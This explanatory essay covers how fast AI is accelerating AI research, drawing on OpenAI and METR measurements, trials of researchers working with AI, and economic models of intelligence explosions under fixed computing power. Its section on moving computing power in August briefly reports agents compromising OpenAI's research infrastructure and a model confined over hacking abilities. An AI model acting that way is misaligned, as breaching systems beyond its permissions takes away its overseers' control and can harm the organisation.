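Economists who study automation usually rely on O*NET, an American database of occupations and their tasks. Epoch AI found it too vague for AI research. Under the closest occupation, the first task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computers, which could describe almost anything a laboratory does. In June 2026, Joe Kwon, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho therefore proposed a list of more than 60 tasks, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced as a sharper tool for tracking automation. The tasks fall into six phases:

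| Phase | Work it includes |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and testing models, managing hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyze | Studying experiments, models, their use and other people's work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress and decisions |

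OpenAI adopted this list in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. The paper describes research much as Kremer described production in the O-ring model. It says that AI models improve when every step goes right, and that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers mostly use coding agents, such as OpenAI's own Codex, which write and run programs. In mid-August, these agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less than one.

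A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives its main figures, which the table combines with those from September:

| Measure | Earlier figure | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
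| Median researcher's daily use of AI, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Unaided success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

Success was hard to measure. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably excludes a good deal of exploratory research, where even the researcher may not know for weeks whether an idea was sound. "Researcher" here also includes managers and the people who maintain the research computers.

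The rise from 23% to 46% reflects a change in the mix of tasks as well as better agents, so researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over. According to the September report, over the previous six months people had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, an agent working alone would complete both about 20% of the time.

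### Busy agents and fast research

More agent runtime does not necessarily mean faster research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent labour produces 3.1 times as much science. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much runtime as one that spends the night finding a better training method. Most of the experiments Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran, for example, led to nothing useful.

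The November report groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. How researchers divide their time is an input. The outputs are lines of code changed, the number of experiments, and a measure of model capability called OpenAI ECI. ECI is also the abbreviation for Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Of the three outputs, only OpenAI ECI measures the finished models. Code and experiments each come from a single phase of research, and a laboratory could double both without building better models any sooner.

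In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, and it had risen along with the use of Codex. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, which would have led researchers to run more experiments even without agents. The published figures do not separate the two causes.

Success rates are closer to what matters, though they are not speeds either. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and that instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If a failed attempt is worthless and the researcher then has to do the task, the expected time is

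0.5 + (1 − success rate) × 3 hours

At March's success rate of 23%, this is 2.8 hours, so the agent saves hardly any time. At October's 46%, it is 2.1 hours, and the researcher works 1.4 times as fast. If instructing and checking took almost an hour and a half, the agent would save no time even at October's rate. The half hour is invented, but the calculation shows why the time spent checking can matter as much as the agent's ability.

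Ordinary software companies already show this effect. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that had adopted AI coding tools with those that had not yet. The tools raised programmers' productivity more than they raised the firms' software output. With agents, the reason was code review, in which colleagues check a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* similarly reports that developers with AI write much more code but do not release correspondingly more new software.

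Amdahl's law does not account for such side effects. Stockfish's new evaluation function made its search more productive, while faster coding at these firms created more work for reviewers.

### An example with invented time shares

Even without such side effects, uneven progress across tasks limits the pace of research overall. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) argues that how much AI can accelerate a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

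The next table uses the six phases as an illustration. All its time shares and speedups are invented. The only guidance comes from Epoch AI's 2024 interviews with AI researchers, who described coming up with hypotheses quickly and taking much longer to implement them. The "build" phase therefore gets the largest share.

| Phase | Share of time before | Speedup | Time left, out of 100 | Share of time after |
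|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 10% | none | 10 | 22% |
| Design | 15% | 1.5 times | 10 | 22% |
| Build | 40% | 5 times | 8 | 18% |
| Run | 15% | 3 times | 5 | 11% |
| Analyze | 15% | 2 times | 7.5 | 16% |
| Communicate | 5% | none | 5 | 11% |
| Total | 100% | 2.2 times | 45.5 | 100% |

Building becomes five times as fast, but research as a whole becomes only 2.2 times as fast. If only building improved, research would be about 1.5 times as fast. The result changes little with how easily one kind of work can replace another. The constant-elasticity formula gives a speedup of 1.8 times when σ is 0.3 and 2.6 times when σ is 1, a much narrower range than in the examples where some tasks became infinitely productive.

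The last column shows where the next improvement would help most. Making decisions twice as fast would have sped up research by 5% before AI, compared with 12% afterwards. Building has gone from 40% of the researchers' time to 18%, so further improvement there would help less than it used to.

The table shows researchers' hours, not calendar time. An agent that monitors a training run overnight saves a researcher from doing so, but the run takes just as long. Whether better thinking can replace some of those runs is a separate question.

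### Researchers move to what agents do badly

OpenAI expects the shift in the last column. In its September report, it predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It also says that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

Technical support is a bottleneck that has already eased. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting, and fewer people came to the sessions during 2026. One team stopped holding them and used the time to improve its systems. Questions also declined on a main internal support channel, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken them over. Progress in one area freed skilled people to work on another, which was the second reason the commenter gave Maxwell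 for expecting economies to get around their bottlenecks.

What the agents worked on fits the same pattern. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch AI's categories. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every category had grown, with noticeable growth in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the text. That small share is weaker evidence than it looks, because planning takes far fewer words than programming and an agent could influence a major decision in a paragraph.

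Interviews in the November report support it, however. Researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". When asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they said people had come up with them. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If people lose that advantage, deciding and designing may not stay bottlenecks for long.

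OpenAI also asked 101 people how many colleagues they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of their team. If they meant that the remaining 60% with agents would get as much done as the full team without them, then agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is based on opinions about a hypothetical trade, not a measurement, but it is far below what 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher might suggest.

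### Moving computing power in August

New security rules were an unplanned test of how easily OpenAI could work around a restriction. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new rules.

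The second restriction applied to only one family of models. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and confined it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that the other models had been using about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra, so Astra had roughly a quarter of the total in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total fell by only about 2%. Much of the work stopped when OpenAI restricted a service that many experiments shared, but after it restricted one of several uses, researchers found other work for most of the processors within a week.

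The processors stayed in use, but research may not have progressed as fast as before. If the other experiments had been more valuable than the ones on Astra, researchers would presumably have run them already. They may also have repeated experiments on weaker models when they wanted to learn about the strongest one. The episode shows that computing power is easy to move between projects, but not that one project can replace another.

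### METR's tests of research ability

METR measures AI ability by the length of task that a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, and then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time an expert needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β (beta) measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

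*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete in METR's original tests had doubled every four months, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

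OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the same kind for real work. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical lengths for its two groups of tasks, the same curve gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon would then have doubled about every five months, not much slower than in METR's original tests. For an 80% chance of success, the October horizon would be only about 16 minutes.

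Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long when estimated from METR's data as in OpenAI's internal results for matching models. Naam's figures imply a horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam's explanation is that tests have to use tasks that software can mark right or wrong, whereas real work is messier.

That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the two kinds of task differ in other ways. Naam also discusses the objection that some delegated tasks are impossible. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect agent could complete only 80%. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

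METR also tried to test judgment, and Newsroom America describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. OpenAI's researchers also criticized their agents' work on deciding and designing, which includes choosing a good test.

### Trials of how fast people work with AI

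A controlled trial can measure speed directly. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that in METR's first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. The developers had believed the tools made them faster, which is a reason for caution about surveys like OpenAI's.

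METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker and colleagues concluded that its data were unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any tasks without AI. These were probably the developers AI helps most, so the trial would underestimate AI's benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have attracted different people. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

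The latest trial avoids the problem of refusals by giving everyone AI. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tuned a model (trained it further for a particular purpose). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

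The trial was a pilot and did not measure how fast people would have been without AI, but it does show that one model upgrade can nearly double a person's speed at a research task. However, speeding up a script is close to ideal work for an agent, because every attempt can be scored by timing it. Of the six phases, the participants only had to build, run and analyze, since METR had already decided what was worth doing.

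### The pace of a whole laboratory

Only measurements of finished models can show whether faster tasks have made a whole laboratory faster. METR attempted such an assessment at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

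The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On that estimate, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

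Anthropic's data allow a rough check with Amdahl's law. The company estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The estimate weights tasks by the human time they take, so 26% can serve as the share of time in the formula. Even if Claude had done this work instantly and without supervision, research would have been only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

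METR's 1.7 is higher, for several possible reasons. Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead, and its share may have grown between August and October. AI might improve the quality of research as well as its speed, for example by finding a better training method that people would have missed, which the law does not include. The index is also uncertain because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

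In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be important evidence against Maxwell's argument, but outsiders cannot examine it. Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

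## AI research with a fixed supply of computing power

Each copy of a capable AI model can read, plan and write code, so running more copies could enormously increase the supply of research thinking. The supply of processors for experiments is harder to increase because they require manufacturing, housing and power. If AI provided almost unlimited thinking while the computing power for experiments stayed the same, AI systems might still design better successors at an ever faster pace. Or they might spend most of their time waiting for processors, and progress would slow down after a short burst.

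### Maxwell's estimate of 58 years

In 2013, Maxwell calculated how quickly an AI would improve its own software on fixed hardware, using the equation

du/dt = r × h × u

Here u is the quality of the software, h is the amount of hardware, r is how easily the AI finds improvements, and du/dt is how much u rises per year. Maxwell treated u × h as the AI's intelligence, so an AI that is twice as intelligent improves itself twice as fast. If h and r stay constant, software quality grows by the same percentage every year.

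To find that percentage, Maxwell imagined that AI research had begun in 2000 and that in 2080 an AI would equal all the world's AI researchers combined. Maxwell measured quality in years of research, so the AI would start at 80 and add 1 in its first year, matching the researchers' pace, which is growth of 1.25%. Maxwell put the doubling time at about 58 years, though the exact figure is 55.

This result depends heavily on the unit used to measure software quality. Counting quality in years of research assumes that each year adds the same amount, so the eightieth year improves the software by only about 1%. Measured progress has been much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses one estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality falls by two-thirds every year. If quality is measured by this efficiency, an AI that matched the researchers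 would double it in under eight months. That figure is too optimistic for fixed hardware, however, because research staffs and computing budgets were growing rapidly while this progress was made.

Maxwell also considered what happens if improvements get harder to find. Suppose each group of improvements doubles the software's quality. If each group takes twice as much work as the one before, the doubling time stays constant. If it takes less than twice as much, progress speeds up, and if it takes more, progress slows down. Economists express the same condition with the "returns to research", the number of times quality doubles when total research effort doubles once. A self-improving AI accelerates if this number is above 1.

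The equation leaves out experiments. More hardware makes Maxwell's AI think faster, but the AI never has to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

### A model with thinking and experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat thinking and experiments as separate inputs. Algorithms improve according to

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

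- A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- A^φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ (phi) is 1, the same effort brings the same percentage improvement every year. Below 1, percentage improvements get harder to find, and above 1 they get easier.
- F(K, L) is research effort. It combines K, the computing power for experiments, with L, the labour of researchers, through the constant-elasticity formula. K has the weight γ (gamma) and L has the weight 1 − γ.
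- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort brings only twice the progress.

The feedback comes from labour. Once AI can replace human researchers, total labour is

L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is the number of people, K_inf is the computing power set aside for running AI researchers, and c is how much of it one AI researcher needs at the start. Better algorithms let the same processors run more AI researchers, so L grows with A. Whitfill and Wu hold everything except A and L constant and ask whether growth runs away, with the growth rate rising until A becomes infinite at a finite date. Real algorithms would reach some limit before then.

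| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Condition for runaway growth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | The fixed supply of experiments puts a ceiling on research effort |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | More labour always helps, but only in proportion to its weight |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Labour can take the place of experiments |

The condition for σ below 1 is very demanding because if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers would already produce runaway growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. The condition for σ above 1 is the same as returns to research above 1. Maxwell's equation corresponds to φ = 0 and λ = 1, with no need for experiments. In that case φ + λ is exactly 1, so growth is steady and right at the threshold for runaway growth.

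Algorithms keep improving even without runaway growth. If φ is 0.5 and research effort has reached its ceiling, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

The ceiling can also be high enough to allow a large speedup first. The next table gives thinking and experiments equal weights, keeps computing power at 1 and increases labour from 1:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling |
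|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

When σ is 0.8, runaway growth is possible only if φ is above 1, but research effort still rises fivefold, which would be a large change for a company or government that had to respond to it.

These figures leave out duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, the 30-fold increase in effort at σ = 2 makes progress only about 5.5 times as fast. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a manufacturer can double its output by doubling all its inputs, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work produces almost nothing of value.

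### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies bought. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during this period.

A company's response to such a change shows how easily it can replace one input with the other. Suppose the price of computing power halves relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, the company buys 1.4 times as much computing power per employee, and its computing bill shrinks relative to its payroll. If σ is 2.58, it buys six times as much, and the bill triples relative to the payroll. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, thinking and computing power are good substitutes, and runaway growth is possible.

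Whitfill and Wu then replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the computing power for research divided by the computing power used for training. They did this because researchers may need to test an idea in a model nearly as large as the leading ones to know whether it will work there. Training runs had grown so much that each such experiment became more expensive, even as each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as buyers do when something they can't replace gets more expensive. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grew too.

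One test favours the version with near-frontier experiments. If the simpler version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, Whitfill and Wu point out that the simpler version has better data.

The data are weak in both cases. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power most companies used for research. They used a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They therefore assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments was constant, which is a poor basis for estimating how companies trade experiments against labour.

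The ratio may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, σ would not be affected, but if it changed over the years, both estimates would be biased. Whitfill and Wu also had to fill in many wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and guess which chips each company was using.

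### The case for a computing bottleneck, and Davidson's reply

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, people had to borrow a value of σ from other industries. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett said they knew of no good estimate for AI research. But labour and capital are complements in much of the economy, and a well-known estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. They argued that with a similar value, the progress of an AI that improves only its own software would stall before it became ten times as efficient.

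Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that factory data were a poor guide, partly because they record what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher, and the median answer was six times. That is roughly the highest speedup that unlimited labour could bring with σ at 0.7 and equal weights, so the researchers' guess is hard to reconcile with the factory estimate.

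Davidson also argues that computing power matters only because it allows experiments. If better algorithms halve the computing power a model needs, a company with the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, this would multiply K as well as L by A, and there would be runaway growth whenever φ + λ is above 1, whatever the value of σ.

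The reply to this is the argument for counting near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms make an experiment more powerful, but they also make the leading model it is meant to inform more powerful, so the company still can't run more experiments close to that model's size.

Davidson doubts that researchers need experiments of that size, since they might learn to predict large models from ever smaller ones. Davidson also argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives growth rates consistent with that fall. Training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while a recent estimate puts growth in the world's supply of AI chips at 3.3-fold a year.

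### Improvements that need large models

Steady progress is weaker evidence than it seems if much of it came from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain in efficiency to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose benefits grow with computing power. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho concluded that earlier models of self-improving AI had probably overestimated the contribution of research effort. If developers stopped making training runs larger, some of the progress attributed to better ideas would stop too.

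Large experiments may also be necessary to find such improvements. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other innovations look useful only at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length, for example, would probably have been a waste of time. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson reports similar findings from a team at the University of Chicago. The algorithms that improved large models most also took the most computing power to discover and test.

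*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for this pattern. Developers expected their computing budgets to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best in large models. If budgets stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that suit the computing power they have, much as engineers found ways to save energy when oil became expensive. Past progress may therefore exaggerate how much fixed computing power would limit research. Ho accepts that many improvements, particularly better training data, might not depend on scale, but asks why nobody has already found them if they are easy to find.

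Davidson's highest-ranked objection is that only one route to better AI has to work, and some routes may not need experiments that use much computing power. Researchers might design better experiments, improve the software around a model or have models generate their own training data. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* lists similar suggestions from AI researchers, such as removing subtle bugs and stopping unpromising experiments early. The researchers also noted that experiments would still take time to run. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* raises another obstacle that clever use of processors would not remove, the need for real-world data.

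Davidson also finds it hard to believe that a practically unlimited number of superb researchers could make progress only six times as fast, and considers even a ceiling of 30 times rather low. This view rests on judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

Researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought that with a tenth of their computing power they would make progress only 40% more slowly. If σ is 1, this implies a weight of about 0.22 for computing power. Company spending suggests a much larger weight, since by one estimate salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing models. With a weight of two thirds, losing nine tenths of the computing power would slow research by almost 80%. Either the researchers underestimated how much they would slow down, or companies also buy computing power for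 purposes other than the experiments the researchers had in mind.

Davidson concluded that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that its exact value within this range matters little at first. In the formula with equal weights, a hundredfold increase in thinking multiplies research effort by 6 if σ is 0.83 and by 10 if σ is 1. But a thousandfold increase multiplies it by 10 and 32 respectively, which is already a large difference.

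The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Davidson gave a 10 to 40% chance that software alone would bring a 100,000-fold gain in effective training power within a year. Ho, who expects strong computing bottlenecks, put the chance of a similar gain in software at about 15%.

### Forethought's forecast

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what would happen after AI research is fully automated. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the person and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold while computing power stays constant.

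The simulation draws three uncertain numbers at random and repeats this many times:

- **Initial speedup:** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research:** These range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress therefore continues to accelerate in about 60% of the runs.
- **Room for improvement:** Software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches a limit. Returns fall as it gets closer.

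| Amount of ordinary AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If computing power stayed fixed, three years of ordinary progress would therefore require six years' worth of software improvements.

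At the median initial speedup, software progress would be eight times as fast. If it stayed at that pace, one year would bring eight years of software progress, equivalent to four years of ordinary AI progress. That passes the three-year mark without further acceleration, so the 60% figure does not depend mainly on runaway growth. Ten years of AI progress in one year would require 20 years of software progress, so the pace would usually have to keep rising.

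The estimate of the initial speedup is partly guesswork. Five AI researchers estimated, on average, that overall progress would become 5 times faster, but 14 times faster when asked about each source of speedup separately. Still, Forethought's range allows for strong bottlenecks. With equal weights and no duplicated work, 900 times the labour multiplies research effort by 2 if σ is 0.5, by 8 if it is 0.8 and by 30 if it is 1.

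The forecasts for what happens after the initial speedup depend on the stronger assumption that σ is exactly 1. If σ were lower, each further increase in AI labour would help less, which would weaken the forecast of ten years of progress in one year more than the forecast of three. Davidson and Houlden call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. They also leave out growth in computing power, which would probably continue and make progress faster.

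### Experiments that could measure σ

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare how much progress they make. Because this would be expensive, it suggests that companies could instead vary the amount of AI labour rather than human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

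The managers' answers would reveal only a limited amount about σ, because few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish between its possible values. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort 1.33 times if σ is 0.5, 1.41 times if it is 1 and 1.46 times if it is 2. A tenfold increase in labour raises it 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times, which an experiment could distinguish more easily. A company could run this experiment by giving a randomly chosen team ten times as many AI agents, though it could not do the same with human researchers.

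Ho and Whitfill have also called for studies of whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Such studies would directly address the disagreement about near-frontier experiments, but they would need funding for the large runs.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) argues that experiments are unlikely to settle the question soon. Any experiment in the next year or two would probably use AI that can't yet do every task in AI research. Its contribution would have diminishing returns because of the tasks it can't do, and researchers might mistake this for a limit that would also apply to AI that could do them all.

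METR (2026) proposed comparing people and AI agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become the better value. The budget covers labour, running the AI and computing power for experiments. In the race to train a small GPT-2 faster, METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder (*METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...*) called the early results for agents underwhelming but said newer models could do better.

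Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows that agents can use a lot of computing power for a small gain. Over two weeks, two agents tried to reduce the number of training steps in a related competition. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 after about 10,000 runs and about 14,000 hours of processor time, or about 7,000 hours for each 1% improvement. But the human record was already highly refined, so people might also have needed many runs to beat it.

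Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger project that comes closer to the experiment the question calls for. The project gave 18 AI models the same hardware (eight processors for up to eight days) and had them work on the same competition in 153 runs. Differences between the models' results show how much improved thinking helps when computing power is fixed, at least for one small task with a clear score.

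### New estimates in 2026

The newest work has not produced a better estimate of σ. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed. Their central estimates of returns to research in three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. Progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if research were fully automated, returns stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared.

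The condition about other bottlenecks matters because, if σ is 1 and computing power has a weight of two thirds, as the estimate of salary costs suggests, labour has a weight of only a third. Returns would then have to exceed 3 for growth to run away, and none of the central estimates is that high. Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes an adjustment for computing bottlenecks, but it also includes one for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous.

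*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to avoid σ by estimating how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity. It calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup, which the paper spreads over the 16 index points gained since early 2025 to estimate an actual increase of about 9% per point.

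The true figure for that period was probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The calculation also combines engineers' opinions of Claude Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. But each point now seems to help more than it used to, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold. A shortage of experiments would make the gain per point fall, so companies could detect it without knowing σ.

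*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also applies reasoning like Maxwell's to AI research. If training a model depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one, research may go through a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up and then stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other algorithm. Spurts are most likely where software can quickly check a result, such as whether a routine runs faster, and less likely where a test requires training a large model.

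Most of these models treat computing power for running AI researchers and for running experiments as separate supplies, but companies have to divide one stock of processors between the two. According to OpenAI figures cited in the paper, the share of the company's research computing power that went to its own coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how efficiency gains and new abilities let AI take over more research tasks from people, but leaves to later work how a company should divide its computing power between AI researchers and their experiments.
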